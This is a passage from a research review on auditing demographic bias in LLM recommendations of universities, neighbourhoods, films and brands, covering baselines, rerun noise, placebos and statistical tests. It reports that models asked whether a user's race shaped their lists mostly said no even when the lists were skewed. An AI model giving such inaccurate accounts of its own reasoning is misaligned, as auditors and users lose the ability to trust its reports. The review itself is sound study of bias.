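The imaginary users were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a request could signal their group in three ways. Some users stated it ("Keep in mind that I am Black"). Others mentioned an associated entity, such as a sport, club or job. The researchers found these entities by prompting each model for its most stereotypical associations with each group, then removing any that came up for several groups. Other users wrote in dialect, such as "I be in school" for "I am in school". The baseline request, which had none of these signals, used Standard American English and generic phrases such as "I play sports".

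To score a list, Kantharuban and colleagues used official statistics on who studies or lives in each recommended place. For a list R and a group g,

mean share = (1/|R|) × Σ (people of group g in r / all people in r)

where the sum runs over every place r in the list. Suppose a list has four universities where 5% of students are Black and one historically Black college where 80% are. The mean share is (4 × 5 + 80)/5, or 20%, so a single recommendation can change the score a great deal.

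The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Each figure is the mean share, in per cent, of the user's own group.

| | No signal | Dialect | Associated entity | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, White | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Universities, Black | 9.4 | 9.5 | 14.0 | 27.6 |
| Universities, Hispanic | 13.0 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 35.1 |
| Universities, Asian | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Neighbourhoods, White | 39.2 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
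| Neighbourhoods, Black | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Neighbourhoods, Hispanic | 35.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| Neighbourhoods, Asian | 10.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

(The baseline figures for universities add up to slightly more than 100, probably because American statistics can count a Hispanic person as White or Black too.)

Users who said they were White got much the same mix of universities as users who gave no signal, while users who said they were Black got universities with about three times the baseline share of Black students. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that White users can mention their race or leave it out and get similar results, while other users have to reveal more to get a personalized answer. They argue that removing every signal removed the stereotypes but left a default that favoured White users.

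The low baseline figures for Black and Asian users are weak evidence for this. Most American students are White, so almost any list of ordinary universities will have a higher White share than Black share, whichever user the model defaults to. The better evidence is how little the White share changes when the user states a race. It didn't move even for neighbourhoods, where it started at 39% and had far more room to rise than for universities, where it started at 78%.

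The paper's appendix reveals a more serious problem. In the main experiment, the models had to reply in a rigid data format. Kantharuban and colleagues also ran the neighbourhood test with ordinary written replies and report the same trends, but the result for White users was quite different. When they stated their race, GPT-4o's White share rose from 41.0% to 59.3%, and the share rose by more than ten points for five of the seven models. GPT-4o's recommendations changed more for White users than for Hispanic users (34.4% to 51.1%) or Asian users (11.8% to 19.5%). The claim that the default already matches what White users get is therefore weaker for written replies, the kind that people actually read.

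The baseline request was in Standard American English, a dialect that could have been a clue that the user was White. This seems to have mattered little, because switching to another group's dialect barely changed the shares, whereas mentioning an entity associated with that group usually raised them.

Dialect seemed to affect how the models described places. Users in every group gave the same range of transport needs, but the explanations tended to stress buses and subways for Black users and cars for Asian users. These words came from a search for the most distinctive terms, which will always find some, so they are weak evidence at best.

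Stating a race could also severely narrow the range of neighbourhoods a model recommended. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users housed only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

An auditor can't find any of this out by asking the model. After each list, the researchers asked whether the user's race had influenced it. When the signal was only a dialect or an associated entity, the answer was yes at most 7.7% of the time. Many of the lists were still skewed when the answer was no. When Gemini answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had listed were on average 17.8% Black, compared with 11.3% at baseline.

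### Which identity the default resembles

Other researchers have given models a series of identities and looked for the one that changes the output least. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, used 100 short scenes in which one character, Alex, speaks to another, Blake, such as an employee asking a supervisor to approve a presentation. In half of them, Blake had power over Alex. Five small models wrote Blake's reply, first with no identities given and then with 112 pairs of identities. Tan and Lee converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far the replies with identities were from the one without.

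They conclude that the models default to a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheist man with centrist views. The evidence is stronger for some of these traits than for others. An able-bodied Blake was closest to the default in all five models, and a middle-aged, native-born or atheist Blake in four. A Caucasian Blake was closest in only three. A male Blake was closest in two models and a female Blake in two. The evidence for a male default comes mainly from Alex, who was male in the closest pairing in all four of those models.

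Closeness to the unlabelled reply may not reveal an assumption. A Buddhist character's reply is likely to mention something Buddhist, but an atheist character has no religious vocabulary to add, so the atheist's reply will resemble the unlabelled one even if the model makes no assumption about Blake's religion. "Able-bodied" and "average-looking" may be close to the default for the same reason.

Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) avoid this difficulty in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* by having models choose between two words, "safe" and "unsafe". Four models, including GPT-5.1, judged 1,530 street photographs from 56 cities. The neutral prompt named no observer, and the other prompts told the model to judge as a person of a given gender, age or race. Averaged over the models, the neutral judgements agreed most with those of the White (about 94%), male (96%)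 and middle-aged (95%) personas.

Every model's neutral judgements agreed more with the male persona (94% to 97%) than with the female one (74% to 94%). They were also closest to the White persona, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5.1, where they were slightly closer to a Hispanic or Middle Eastern persona. Agreement was lowest for the Black and Native American personas, falling to 63% in one case.

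Beneduce and colleagues point out that agreement depends heavily on how often each persona judges a street unsafe. The female persona raised that rate by up to about 26 percentage points over the neutral prompt, so those two sets of judgements could agree on at most about 74% of the photographs, which is also the lowest agreement for women. The finding is therefore that the models rarely judge streets unsafe by default, and do so only slightly more often with the male persona. Whether real men judge the streets this way is unknown, because the photographs came without separate ratings from men and women.

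In both studies the model plays a character, which is different from answering a user. *DAIQ* (2025) is closer to an audit because it examines what models infer about the person who wrote a question that contains no demographic information. When GPT-4.1 inferred that the writer was male, its ordinary answer was closer in content and style to its answer for a man than to its answer for a woman. This is good evidence that an unlabelled answer can have an implied reader. It is weaker evidence about the default in general, because it covers only the questions for which GPT-4.1 had already inferred a male writer.

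### Defaults that lean toward women

Some models default to describing women. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) used six German prompts with no stereotypes to ask eight models to describe a fictional person, and collected about 2,000 descriptions from each model. Four models mostly described women and four mostly described men. Claude 3 Haiku described a woman 93% of the time. Mistral's Nemo had the strongest male default, describing a man 72% of the time.

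The German prompts also contained an unavoidable gender cue, because the noun was either *die Person*, which is grammatically feminine, or *der Mensch*, which is masculine, though both can refer to anyone. The gender of the person described matched the noun's grammatical gender 80% of the time with GPT-4o Mini, but only 53% of the time with Claude 3 Haiku.

We can use these figures to separate the effect of the noun's gender from the model's own preference. If half of the prompts used each noun, and x and y are the shares of women described after the feminine and masculine nouns, then the overall share of women is (x + y)/2 and the rate of matching is (x + 1 − y)/2. GPT-4o Mini described women 64% of the time overall, which together with its matching rate gives 94% for x and 34% for y. For Claude 3 Haiku, x is 96% and y is 90%. Most of GPT-4o Mini's apparent preference for women is therefore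 a response to the noun, while Claude 3 Haiku's preference hardly depends on it.

English wording can have an effect just as large. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images of people from four neutral prompts and classified them with software. GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone". Gemini's image generator produced women 93.7% of the time across all four prompts. The results for race were similar for both models, with more than 96% of their images classified as White.

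Both studies concern the people a model depicts, who may differ from the default user its recommendations are tailored to. A chatbot that usually invents female characters might still recommend films it associates with men. But the results show that a model's default person can't generally be assumed to be male, and that an auditor can change a default by replacing one apparently neutral word with another.

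### A lean without an assumed user

A default can also favour one group when the model isn't assuming anything about anyone's identity. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for people who write posts, not for users. The 10,000 posts in the study came from 1,000 people on Twitter (now X) who had stated their age, race, politics and other traits in a survey. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly chose ten posts from a pool of 100. In the simplest version of the test, the models were given only the text.

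The reference was the pool of posts, as in the older study of Twitter search. The share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest, and the share by authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. Black authors were under-represented by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Left-leaning and right-leaning authors were both favoured over those in the centre.

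Much of the age gap probably comes from subject matter. The models strongly preferred posts about news and social concerns, which made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. A model with that preference will favour older authors even if it neither receives nor infers their ages.

When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the demographic effects typically shrank by about a third, and most remained statistically significant. Giving the models each author's traits, in addition to the post's likes and the author's follower count, changed the results comparatively little.

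The age skew depended heavily on the instruction. A request for controversial posts produced a skew of 11.5 points, while a request for popular ones produced a skew of 1.7 points in the opposite direction. Neither request mentions age, so an auditor could call both neutral.

The same mechanism could apply to users. A chatbot may recommend prestigious universities to everybody because of their prestige, without assuming a particular kind of user, and its list may suit some groups better because of who attends those universities. "Assumed user" would then be a misleading name for the problem, but the list would still not be neutral.

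### What a leaning default does to the audit

If the neutral list already favors some groups, similarity to it doesn't measure fair treatment. A group's results may be close to the neutral list because that list already suits its members. Another group's results may be far from it because the system stereotypes members who mention their identity, or because the neutral list ignores what they want, and the similarity score is the same either way.

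Tan and Lee found some evidence that a reply's distance from the default is separate from its quality. They had GPT-4o Mini compare each labelled reply with the unlabelled one for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When Blake was labelled old, the replies were furthest from the default in four of the five models, and scored worst among the age groups in four. When Blake was labelled Buddhist, the replies were furthest in four models but scored best among the religions in three. Atheist replies were closest to the default in four models and scored worst in all five. The scores are rough, since human judges agreed only moderately with GPT-4o Mini's verdicts, but they give no reason to treat closeness to the default as a sign of good service.

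Defenders of FaiRLLM can reply that it was designed to detect a default that leans towards some groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that unlabelled recommendations favour certain groups because of the model's training data, so a default that resembles the White users' list is a finding of their audit, not an objection to it.

That reply works for FaiRLLM as its designers describe it, but not for every later use of the neutral list. Deldjoo and Di Noia adopt FaiRLLM's definition of fairness, which concerns unlabelled recommendations, yet describe the neutral list as a baseline "reflecting the model's unbiased recommendations". If the list were unbiased by construction, there would be nothing for that definition to test. Their description also fits badly with their own warning that preferences can reveal a user's gender, since their neutral list depends on preferences. (Their separate check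 against recorded preferences doesn't need the neutral list to be unbiased.)

Even on Zhang and colleagues' terms, the audit can detect a lean only if the model changes its recommendations in response to labels such as gender. If a developer trained the model to ignore gender and give everyone the old neutral list, full of action films, SNSR would fall to 0, but the list would lean as much as before. To detect that lean, an auditor has to examine what is in the neutral list, as Kantharuban and colleagues did when they counted who lived in the recommended neighbourhoods.

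## How much would the lists differ if there were no bias?

A language model can return different lists for the same request. If two neutral lists of ten films share only seven titles, a "woman" list that shares seven titles with the neutral one is no evidence that the word "woman" changed the recommendations. To interpret a low similarity, an auditor therefore needs to know the rerun overlap, the similarity between two lists produced by the same request. Hannák and colleagues measured the equivalent for search engines with pairs of identical accounts, whereas Zhang and colleagues relied on a temperature of zero.

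### Why identical requests give different lists

Lists vary partly because the model chooses words at random, to a degree controlled by the temperature setting. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025) had three small open models rank 20 films for each user, five times with the same prompt and five times with each of several variations. Before the models were trained for the task, the quality of a user's rankings had a standard deviation of around 30% of its average. Training cut this to between 10% and 20%.

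A temperature of zero removes the random choice but not all of the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch can affect the order of the additions. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit can change which word scores highest when two are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which other requests share theirs.

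This effect is small for single decisions. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, tested four locally run models at temperature zero. Three gave the same answer on every repeat, and the fourth gave a different answer 2.7% of the time. For a model on a company's servers, the figure was 2.3%. But a list of 20 titles has many more chances for a near tie, and once one title changes, the model writes the rest of the list from a different starting point.

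Chatbots that search the web vary more, because they may find different pages each time. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) sent 50 questions about which product or service to buy to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning effort. They repeated every question 30 times within a day. Depending on the configuration, the average rerun overlap was 0.40 to 0.74 for the websites the models consulted and 0.50 to 0.61 for the brands they recommended. Two lists of ten brands with that much overlap would have about seven in common.

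Rerun overlap also depends on the subject. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) measured it with rank-biased overlap and found an average of 0.68 for app recommendations, with 0.91 for music streaming apps and 0.30 for font-changing apps. Music streaming is dominated by a few famous apps, unlike font changing, where no app dominates. An auditor therefore can't apply the rerun overlap from one subject to another.

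Other differences come from how the auditor counts titles. If two lists contain the same ten films but spell two of them differently, a program that compares the text will find eight shared titles out of twelve, a similarity of 0.67. Models also invent some titles and repeat others. In an early version of Goksu and colleagues' film recommender, 2% of the recommended films were not in the catalogue, and almost none of the lists had exactly ten items. Restricting the model to the catalogue removed the invented films, but in later versions 8% to 11% of recommendations still repeated a film already on the list.

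### A label is also extra words

Rewording a request can change the list even when the meaning stays the same. When Jack and colleagues made changes as small as replacing "best CRM" (customer management software) with "top CRM", the overlap between recommended brands fell to 0.29. That is lower than the 0.33 they found between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models given identical questions.

Goksu and colleagues found a smaller effect in their film recommender, which ran at temperature zero. They reworded the instruction in four ways and compared each resulting list with the original list. The average overlap was 0.68, rising to 0.75 after they trained the model on 37 differently worded instructions. The gender and age labels discussed earlier gave higher overlaps of 0.82 to 0.83. In lists of ten, rewording therefore replaced one to two films, and a label replaced about one.

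This comparison isn't quite fair, though it makes the labels look harmless. The figures for labels come from a later version of the model, trained with a different format for film titles. The rewordings also changed the instruction itself, while a label adds only a few words. A fairer test would compare the label with an irrelevant edit of the same size in the same version of the model.

The same problem affects every neutral-list audit, because the labelled request contains words that the neutral one lacks. If the lists differ, the model may be responding to the user's group, to the mention of any personal detail, or to the altered text. Sometimes the requests differ by more than the label. In an illustration in the 2026 paper by Sah and colleagues, a neutral user asks for songs as a fan of Selena Gomez. The labelled version adds "black female" but also "Based on my personality", so the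 user is inviting the model to tailor its answer whatever the label is.

Comparing two labelled requests avoids much of this. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), two otherwise identical requests include either "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". Both mention gender, in the same place and at the same length, so any effect of those features should be similar in both lists. This is a practical reason to compare groups directly, even if the neutral list is neutral.

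But even swapping one word changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. An auditor who ran only the gender swap could have attributed all the changed answers to gender.

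### Ten kinds of buyer

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, May 2026) audited AI assistants to test whether they recommend different brands to different buyers. It shows how much of an apparent difference between groups can be ordinary variation. All four authors work for a company called Unusual, and the paper includes marketing advice for brands.

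The researchers wrote ten personas, such as a self-funded American founder and a finance manager in Germany, and began each question with a description of one of them. They sent eight questions to GPT-5.4 mini at low and at high reasoning effort, and four of the eight to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort. They ran each combination of persona, question and model setting ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs. To measure how much the answers varied when the persona stayed the same, they split each set of ten repeats in half and compared the brands in the two halves.

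| | Overlap, same persona | Overlap, different personas | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 |

The recommendation lists overlapped little even when the persona stayed the same, so an auditor who measured only the overlap between different personas would wrongly conclude that the persona changed most of the recommendations. For GPT-5.4 mini at low effort, the distance (1 minus the overlap) was 0.65 between personas and 0.53 within one, so about four-fifths of the distance between personas was there without any change of persona. For the other two configurations, it was about three-quarters.

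The drops are statistically significant, and some are easy to explain, since German buyers got German accounting software. But the audit had no irrelevant persona as a control, and the overlap between different personas, 0.22 to 0.35, is about the same as the 0.29 the team got from trivial rewordings. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in wording rather than the change in buyer.

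Jack and colleagues use the earlier rerun overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 as their noise level, but this comparison is also rough. That figure comes from comparing single answers, while the persona figures come from comparing brands pooled over five or ten answers. The paper's most striking number is that up to 75% of recommended mid-sized brands changed with the persona. The team did not adjust this number for noise because they had too little data to estimate the noise for each size of brand.

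The noise also differed between personas. Overlap between repeats was 0.65 for an American online retailer but 0.27 for the German finance manager. If two demographic groups differed this way, the group with less stable lists would tend to look further from the neutral list even if both groups typically got the same recommendations. This would show up as unfairness in SNSR. An auditor therefore needs to measure the overlap between repeats separately for each group.

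### Uncertainty about the user and about the prompt

Sah and colleagues argue that fairness audits should take account of a model's uncertainty. They describe uncertainty as entropy, which is zero if a model always produces the same ranking and rises as it spreads its probability over more rankings. For evidence that uncertainty makes recommendations less reliable, they rely on a summary of earlier studies, chiefly the one by Kweon and colleagues. They ran their own audit of Gemini 1.5 Flash at temperature zero and tested misspelled labels and French prompts. Those tests show whether the gaps between groups persist, but not how much two lists from the same request would differ.

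Kweon and colleagues split the entropy into two parts:

total uncertainty = recommendation uncertainty + prompt uncertainty

Recommendation uncertainty is the average entropy when the prompt stays fixed. It reflects how hard it is to tell which candidates the user wants. Prompt uncertainty is the extra entropy from writing the prompt in different ways, including changing the order of the candidates. Among the users whose tastes were hardest to predict, prompt uncertainty made up about 19% of total uncertainty for Llama 3 8B and nearly half for Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Its share was smaller in larger models.

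Repeating an identical request measures only recommendation uncertainty, so an auditor also has to vary the wording. Kweon and colleagues also found that the users who got the best recommendations had the most stable rankings. So if a model serves one group worse, that group's lists may also be less stable, which is another reason not to assume noise affects every group equally.

### An effect that disappears

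Suppose an auditor asks for ten films three times, first with no label, then as a woman, then as a man. The woman's list shares six titles with the neutral list, a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. The man's shares eight, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. SNSR is 0.24, wider than any of the Jaccard ranges reported earlier for ChatGPT or GPT-4o, and the default seems to favour men.

The first remedy is to repeat the requests. The auditor runs five rounds in all and sends the neutral request twice in each. These invented results show how many titles each list shares with the first neutral list of its round:

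| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second neutral list | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0.57 |
| "Woman" | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0.54 |
| "Man" | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0.62 |

The overlap between the neutral list and a rerun of it is 0.57, and the labelled lists fall on either side of that figure. The man's lists resemble the neutral list more than the rerun does, which is very unlikely to be an effect of the label. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.07.

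A permutation test checks whether the 0.07 gap could be due to chance. If the label makes no difference, the two labelled lists in any round could equally well have had their labels swapped. With five rounds, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep the labels. In 16 of them, the gap between the averages is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Chance alone would therefore produce such a gap half the time (p = 0.5), so the gap is not evidence that the label has an effect.

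But five rounds are too few to establish an effect. Even if the man's list had been closer in every round, two of the 32 arrangements would have produced a gap that large, giving a p-value of 0.06. An audit with 500 singers avoids this problem because each singer can serve as a round.

The auditor has to swap labels within rounds, because some requests produce more stable lists than others and a shuffle across all of them would lose the pairing. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that a test based on the gap between the highest and lowest score within a single round always returns p = 1, because moving the labels doesn't change that gap. SNSR avoids this problem because it compares averages over many requests. According to *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), shuffling identity labels tests whether identity matters at all, not whether two traits interact, so a positive result can't show that Black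 women face a bias beyond the separate effects of race and gender.

### When overlap hides a real effect

Comparing overlaps can also miss a bias that exists. Suppose a film appears in a share p of women's lists and a share q of men's. A woman's list and a man's list disagree about the film with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two lists from the same group also disagree sometimes, with probability 2p(1 − p) for women and 2q(1 − q) for men. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between the groups leaves

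(p − q)²

If the film appears in 60% of women's lists and 50% of men's, a woman's list and a man's list disagree about it 50% of the time, compared with 49% on average for two lists from the same group. The ten-point difference in how often the film appears adds one point of disagreement. *Instability Floors* gives this result for yes-or-no decisions, and the same algebra applies to each title in a list. The paper also recommends testing the direction of the change, which here means comparing 60% with 50%.

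### Placebos, paraphrases and many tests

The overlap between reruns shows how much the lists vary when the request stays the same. To measure the effect of adding a word, the auditor can add an irrelevant one as a placebo, such as "left-handed" in "I am a left-handed fan of". If "left-handed" changes the list as much as "female" does, the audit provides no evidence that the system responds to gender in particular.

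*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used the word "standing" as a placebo in place of "White" or "Black" in a selection task. Averaged over five models, the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". An extra word alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of "Black". The placebo matters less for comparing the two groups, because subtracting its effect from both leaves the difference at 0.077.

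A placebo can also explain an apparently fair result. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under names that signalled different races, the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race specifically.

Paraphrasing a request is a stricter test than rerunning it unchanged, provided the paraphrase changes about as much text as the label does. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing 5% of a medical case changed 6% of one model's answers about whether the patient could manage at home, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. They then re-examined an earlier study of medical advice, using two Llama 3.1 models. Of 24 effects of gender or writing style, 14 exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a matched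 paraphrase.

This test is strict because some paraphrases change the meaning, but it can still detect a real bias. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in biographies of professors and nurses, Qwen3 models shifted consistently toward "nurse" for women. With the larger model, changing the gender altered only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, but the shift in the underlying scores was clear. A label can therefore push answers in one direction even if it changes no more of them than a paraphrase does.

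The last remedy is to correct for the number of tests. An audit of eight attributes, in music and films, with three similarity measures, produces 48 ranges. If there were no bias and the auditor tested each range at the usual 5% level, two or three would look significant on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a range here would need a p-value of about 0.001 or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and the k-th passes if it is no larger than 0.05 × k/48. The largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones count as findings. This procedure aims to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, gives its fairness results under both corrections, because Bonferroni reduces false alarms and Benjamini-Hochberg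 reduces missed problems.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used most of these safeguards. They gave models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, or in a name that suggested them, and used the same random seed for each pair of requests. They also measured how often the models' answers changed when the request stayed the same. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This does not establish that the models were fair. In the smaller study, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended strong opioids.

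## Does a different list mean a stereotyped list?

Even when a label changes a list more than chance would, the user may prefer the new titles. This is Deldjoo and Di Noia's main objection to FaiRLLM.

Deldjoo and Di Noia give the example of a user who likes comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the user is described as female, the system returns a mostly different list that suits her about as well as the neutral one. An audit of overlap would count this change as bias, but they call the result fair. When she is described as a female teenager, the system returns a list that closely resembles the neutral one but contains none of the films she liked, while the neutral list contained two. They call this result unfair, although an audit of overlap would find little bias.

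### Comparing only the films a user liked

To apply this idea, an auditor needs real users with recorded tastes. Deldjoo and Di Noia took 150 people from MovieLens and split each person's ratings by date. They chose ten films from the earlier ratings to describe the person's taste, selecting them at random, by rating or by date. They hid the later ratings, about 27 per person, from the model. They then asked the model for ten films, first without a label and then with the user's sex, age group or both.

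They then removed from each list every film that the user hadn't liked in the hidden ratings, and compared what was left:

similarity = liked films in both lists / liked films in either list

From there the method is the same as FaiRLLM's. These are the Jaccard results when the request described users by their top-rated films:

| | Sex | Age | Sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNSR, whole lists | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.129 |
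| SNSR, liked films only | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| Highest similarity, whole lists | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.602 |
| Highest similarity, liked films only | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.106 |

Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that the system looks fairer when judged by what users like, and report that the gaps are consistently 3 to 10 times smaller. In their tables, that holds for four of the nine Jaccard comparisons. In four others the gap shrinks less than threefold, and in one, for sex, it grows from 0.001 to 0.021. The increase comes from the profiles of randomly chosen films, where even the whole lists had a similarity of only about 0.17. Similarity would be this low if the program drew different films for the neutral and labelled requests, and those results would then be weak evidence about the effect of labels.

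The smaller gaps are also weak evidence of fairness, because the similarities are close to zero and the gap (SNSR) can't exceed the highest of them. For sex and age combined, the gap falls from 0.129 for whole lists to 0.094 for liked films, but rises from 21% to 88% of the highest similarity. Relative to the highest similarity, the gap is larger for liked films than for whole lists in eight of the nine comparisons.

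The program may also have used a different formula. The fractions in the published averages fit a sample with only eight women in the oldest age group. Their scores would then add up to 0.1, since their average is 0.0125. By the formula above, the obvious way to get that total is for one woman's two lists to contain ten different films she liked between them, with only one in both. It is much more likely that the program divided a single liked film by ten, the length of the list. If so, two identical lists with one liked film would score 0.1 instead of 1, and the low similarities mostly reflect how rarely the model recommended something the user went on to like.

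Deldjoo and Di Noia also report that combining sex and age widens the gaps. Most of the widening comes from dividing users into smaller groups, rather than, as they suggest, from a more detailed identity giving the model more to stereotype. When the request mentioned only the user's sex, the gap in liked films between men and women was 0.015. Dividing the results of those same requests into six groups by sex and age gives a gap of 0.074, although none of the requests mentioned age. Mentioning both traits raised the gap only a little more, to 0.094. A finer division can never produce a smaller gap, because a group's average lies between the averages of its subgroups. The 0.094 is also the difference between two small groups, the eight oldest women and what appear to be seven teenage girls.

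They ran the same test on listening records from the music site LastFM, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini. The gaps were generally wider for music than for films, and combined identities again had the widest gaps. GPT-3.5 looked fairer when they compared whole lists, but GPT-4o Mini looked fairer when they compared only what users liked. So the choice of comparison can change which model an auditor would recommend.

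### A different film, equally good

Looking only at liked films removes one fault of overlap but keeps another, because the formula still compares titles. Suppose a user likes both *Die Hard* and *Aliens*, and nothing else on either list:

| Liked films, neutral list | Liked films, labelled list | Similarity | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Die Hard* | *Aliens* | 0 | 0 |
| *Die Hard* | *Die Hard*, *Aliens* | 0.5 | +1 |
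| *Die Hard*, *Aliens* | *Die Hard* | 0.5 | −1 |
| None | None | 0/0 | 0 |

In the top row, the two lists serve the user equally well, but their similarity is the lowest possible. In the next two rows, the label helps one user and harms the other, but the similarity is the same. When neither list contains a liked film, the formula divides zero by zero and the auditor has to choose a value. These recommendations are so inaccurate that this choice affects many users.

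Deldjoo and Nazary avoid these problems by measuring how much each list benefits the user, and subtracting:

ΔB = B(labelled list) − B(neutral list)

B can be a hit score, which records whether the list includes something the user went on to like, or a measure of how well the list ranks such items. A positive ΔB means the label helped. The difference between groups is then

δ = ΔB(men) − ΔB(women)

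In their example, the label raises men's benefit by 0.12 and lowers women's by 0.15, so δ is 0.27 in favour of men. Unlike SNSR, δ shows which group gained. They also propose a measure that needs no labelled list. It compares how well the neutral list serves each group with a target such as equal benefit, but they leave its results for later work.

Their experiment used 80 MovieLens users and an unnamed model. They report twelve tests, six for gender and six for age, which varied how the request described the user and how many worked examples it included. None of the gender results came close to significance, with p-values from 0.37 to 0.73. The correct label lowered women's scores by one to five percentage points in all six gender tests, but the tests used the same people, so they aren't six separate findings.

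The formulas are more useful than Deldjoo and Nazary's evidence of an age difference. That difference, discussed earlier, was the only significant result, with a p-value of 0.022. They take it as confirmation that the differences are not random, but a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests would require a p-value of about 0.004. They also write that the system favoured older users, but their table, read with their own definitions, shows no change for younger users and a loss for older ones.

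### An average gain can hide a stereotype

Even a reliable increase in average benefit would not rule out stereotyping. In the opening film example, the label "woman" added three favourites to one user's list but removed two from another's. The average gain is half a film, so ΔB is positive, but the system still treated both women as if they had the same tastes.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found this pattern when testing how well models' answers match people's values. Giving the model a demographic profile raised average accuracy for five of seven models, by up to 0.27. The gain came entirely from making the answers for members of a group more alike. Real conversation history partly offset the effect, and helped most where stereotyping was worst. The paper therefore recommends judging personalization by how well it preserves differences between individuals. In a recommender audit,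 that would mean reporting how many people in each group gained and how many lost, as well as the average.

### Tastes that came from a recommender

Any test that compares recommendations with users' recorded tastes is affected by the faults in those records. Users can rate only the films they have watched, so recommending one they would have loved but never came across counts as a miss. Ma and colleagues list such selection effects, along with unequal exposure, among the sources of bias in recommender data.

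Suppose a streaming service has spent years showing romances to women and thrillers to men. Many users will have watched and enjoyed some of what they were shown. An auditor who checks a stereotyped list against those viewing histories will find plenty of matches, so the list will look like good personalization even though the service's past recommendations helped shape the histories.

Das and Sakib (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, try to separate preference from bias by how far recommendations diverge between groups and for how long. They suggest that a modest difference may reflect what users want, while a large and lasting one is a sign that feedback has amplified it. An auditor would need repeated measurements to apply this rule, and a large difference could still reflect a real difference in taste.

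Stereotyped recommendations can also be a poor match for what users like. *FAIDER* (2026) presents a method that takes fairness into account as a language model chooses each item. In tests with two models on MovieLens and Amazon data, the method reduced the effect of group labels, and its ten recommendations sometimes included more of the items users liked than the unmodified model's did. The paper attributes this to the unmodified model choosing stereotypical items that users didn't want. That may be right, but the improvement was slight, and on MovieLens the unmodified model found more of the items users liked.

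### A similar list can still be skewed

Overlap can also miss harmful changes. Suppose a job site shows a user ten adverts, two of them for managers. When the user says she is a woman, the site replaces those two with adverts for assistants. The lists share eight of twelve distinct adverts, a similarity of 0.67. Replacing two nursing adverts with two equivalent ones would give the same score.

Rotar and colleagues found a real case in which similarity scores and content supported different conclusions. They asked their three models for five news stories or jobs, based on ten items from a real user's history, with 300 users for each kind of request. The neutral request used "this user", and the others replaced it with "her", "him", "them" or a social role such as "a senior citizen".

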